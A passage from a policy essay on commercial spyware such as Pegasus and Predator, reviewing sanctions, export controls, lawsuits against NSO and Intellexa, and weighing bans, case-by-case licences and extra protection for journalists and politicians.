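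The government can relax these measures as quietly as it imposed them. In December 2025 the Treasury removed three people associated with Intellexa from its sanctions list. Two months earlier, a group of American investors had taken control of NSO, whose new chairman had been Trump's ambassador to Israel. NSO was still on the blacklist when Meta, which owns WhatsApp, went back to court against it, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). American ownership may matter more to whether NSO stays on the blacklist than any change in its customers, but it does not help someone in the position of the rector in Belgrade.

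Export controls apply to the sellers of spyware. Israel's Defense Ministry has to approve spyware exports, and in late 2021 it reportedly cut the list of countries to which Israeli firms could sell such tools from 102 to 37, most of them democracies. The EU has required export licences for some hacking and internet surveillance tools since the end of 2014, and it widened the rules in 2021. These rules might keep spyware from some dictators, but the Greek and Italian cases both took place in democracies. An export licence also gives little assurance about how the customer will use the spyware, unless the seller can see who the targets are and is willing to cut the customer off.

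Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring governments, companies and campaigners together on the whole trade in hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code, under which governments promise to oversee their own agencies, use the tools lawfully and precisely, and control exports. The first supporters included Greece, Hungary, Italy and Poland, where the authorities have been accused of abusing such tools. Israel was not among them. Journalists and opposition parties can quote these written promises, but no one can sue if a government breaks them. In *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, Amirfar (2026) calls for a binding and enforceable framework instead.

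### Taking the sellers to court

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over the use of Pegasus against about 1,400 WhatsApp users. A federal judge in California, Phyllis Hamilton, found NSO liable, and in May 2025 a jury ordered it to pay about $444,000 for WhatsApp's costs and $167 million in punitive damages. Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, reports that Hamilton found the punitive damages excessive and cut them to nine times the costs, or about $4 million, which brought the total to $4.4 million. She also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. NSO appealed.

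Legally, WhatsApp was the victim, because NSO had misused its systems. The total damages come to roughly $3,100 for each user attacked, but the users were not parties to the case and the court awarded them nothing. The order against NSO may protect ordinary people better than any of the other measures, because it covers everyone who uses WhatsApp, whatever their occupation or country. However, NSO can still attack phones in other ways.

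In June 2026 Meta told the court that NSO was breaking the order by sending people malicious links. A WhatsApp investigator had linked 23 new accounts to NSO by their behaviour and their connections to systems that NSO controlled. The company would not say exactly how it found them, because that would help spyware makers avoid detection. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hamilton refused in October to hold NSO in contempt. She said WhatsApp had taken a "calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence. Apple had already dropped a case against NSO in 2024 for fear of exposing its own security methods.

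The judge's position is understandable, because a court should not punish a company on evidence that the company cannot examine. But it leaves the court order hard to enforce for the same reason that people have trouble suing over secret surveillance. Whoever suspects wrongdoing has to reveal how they learned of it to a party that keeps its own conduct secret. Courts sometimes let only the lawyers or an appointed expert see such evidence, which might help here.

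A Greek court went further in February 2026, convicting Dilian and three others linked to Intellexa of illegally accessing computer systems, violating personal data and breaching the secrecy of telecommunications. Rijtano calls this the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The four face up to eight years in prison, but their sentences are suspended until the court hears their appeal. In July, eight victims sued Intellexa and people believed to be linked to it, according to *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (The Straits Times, 2026). Each wants €1 million for moral harm. If they win in full, they will together receive more than WhatsApp did for 1,400 people.

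All these offences concern privacy, and a conviction doesn't require proof of what anybody did with the messages. That made the sellers easier to convict, but it left open a question voters needed answered, which was whether the government had ordered the use of Predator against an opposition party leader who reported being targeted. Prosecutors had shelved that part of the case. Carassava (2026) reports in *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission* that a lawyer for the victims asked them in July to reopen it, citing an Israeli court filing in which Dilian is said to have admitted selling Predator to the Greek authorities. The government has denied using Predator. Even if the admission is genuine, it doesn't show who chose the targets.

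### A ban, a licence or protected categories

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises EU institutions on privacy, suggested in 2022 that the EU ban the development and use of spyware as powerful as Pegasus. A ban would protect ordinary people as well as journalists, without requiring anyone to decide whose protection mattered more. It would also be easier to enforce than a rule limiting the purposes spyware can be used for, because an agency would break it just by owning the software.

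A ban on commercial spyware would hurt people like the kidnapped child whom police could have found by reading a phone. Police could not always use a wiretap instead, because encryption has blocked some of the older ways of listening to suspects. The ban would not end state hacking either, since rich countries would keep the tools their own agencies write. This may be acceptable, because the commercial market supplies spyware to governments that could never have built it.

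Under a licence, agencies could use spyware only with independent approval in each case, as democracies usually require for house searches. The approval would have to name the tool, because a judge who thinks she is approving a wiretap will not expect the agency to copy ten years of messages. An independent reviewer would also need access to the operator's logs, since otherwise only the agency would know whether it had stayed within the approval. The vendor should not be able to alter those logs.

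A licence works badly when the government itself benefits from the search, because nobody involved in granting the licence represents an editor's readers or a candidate's supporters. For this reason, protected categories give extra safeguards to people with certain roles in public life.

The case for giving journalists and political candidates more protection from spyware than other people depends on treating the harm as a harm to democracy. An editor holds her sources' trust on behalf of readers, and a candidate holds campaign plans on behalf of voters. Their protection therefore belongs partly to other people, who have given no grounds for suspicion and cannot defend it in a secret hearing. If hacking an editor harmed only her, there would be no reason to protect her more than a plumber, and she could give up the protection in exchange for a favour from a minister.

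The Media Freedom Act applies this reasoning too narrowly. Of the five hacking cases described earlier, Article 4 would clearly have covered only that of the journalist Thanasis Koukakis, and only if the unknown customer was an EU government. Brejza is a politician, the Italian activists are not obviously journalists, and Serbia is outside the EU. If the reason for protecting journalists is that voters depend on them, it applies at least as strongly to opposition politicians. It also applies to people who run elections, judges and prosecutors investigating the government, and protest organisers.

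It matters who approves the exceptions. British law gives members of Parliament extra protection: hacking their devices or intercepting their communications normally requires the prime minister's approval, as well as that of a minister and a judicial commissioner. For an opposition member, this means the extra check is the leader of a rival party. An outside judge, hearing from a lawyer appointed to argue for the public, would be a better extra check.

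Extra safeguards for politicians and journalists need not give them immunity. A member of parliament may take bribes and a reporter may plan a bombing, so police should be able to investigate them for crimes unrelated to their public work. But the police should not be able to read everything else on the suspect's phone. An independent team could search it for the relevant evidence and withhold the rest from investigators, as courts sometimes arrange when police seize a lawyer's files.

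### Ordinary people

Rules that protect only certain categories of people leave everyone else exposed, probably including most of the targets. Poland's prosecutor general told parliament in 2024 that three agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people in six years. The public knows the names of only a few, many of them politicians, lawyers or activists. Some of the others were no doubt dangerous criminals, but nobody outside the agencies can say how many.

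In the earlier invented example, an agency hacks 100 phones, 20 of them belonging to people in politics or journalism. If none of the hacks is justified, protected categories that worked perfectly would stop 20 of them. A general licence that stopped four in ten hacks in each group would stop 40, but 12 of the politicians and journalists would still be hacked. Both rules together would stop 52 hacks, and the remaining 48 victims would all be private citizens.

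| Rule | Political victims left | Private victims left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 |
| Protected categories only | 0 | 80 |
| General licence only | 12 | 48 |
| Both | 0 | 48 |

Protected categories are therefore no substitute for a licence that covers everybody. A government that offers only protected categories responds to the complaint about democracy but not the one about liberty. A plumber should have the same judicial oversight as an editor, the same limits on what an agency may copy and the same right to learn of the search afterwards. The editor's extra safeguards should be added to these protections without weakening the plumber's.

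A more worrying version of the objection is that reporters and opposition politicians, the people best placed to demand rules on spyware, may lose interest once they are safe. That risk is a good reason to pass both rules in one law. But a reporter who fears for her own phone is less likely to investigate what happened to the plumber's, and his case will probably need somebody like her.

Letting the government decide who counts as an editor is still a danger, but the law can reduce it by banning hacking for certain purposes as well as protecting certain people. If the law bans any hacking to identify a newspaper's sources or learn an opponent's plans, the ban applies whether the phone belongs to an accredited reporter or an unpaid student. Agencies can disguise their purposes, as the Polish agency may have done, so courts need both rules.

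A licence is enough only if the country can enforce it. Greece took almost five years to convict anyone over the Predator spyware, and its courts still have not established who ordered the hacking. Such a government cannot show that it follows its own rules, and it makes sense to stop its agencies from using spyware until it can. The European Parliament proposed roughly this in 2023. The condition is fair to governments that follow the rules, since they can meet it by opening their records to an independent investigator.

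Rules that protect candidates from spyware must also cover messages that agencies already have. If a plumber stands for the council, a rule that takes effect when he registers as a candidate doesn't cover messages an agency copied the year before. The agency should have to delete those messages, or seal them so that only a judge can open them, before his first campaign meeting.
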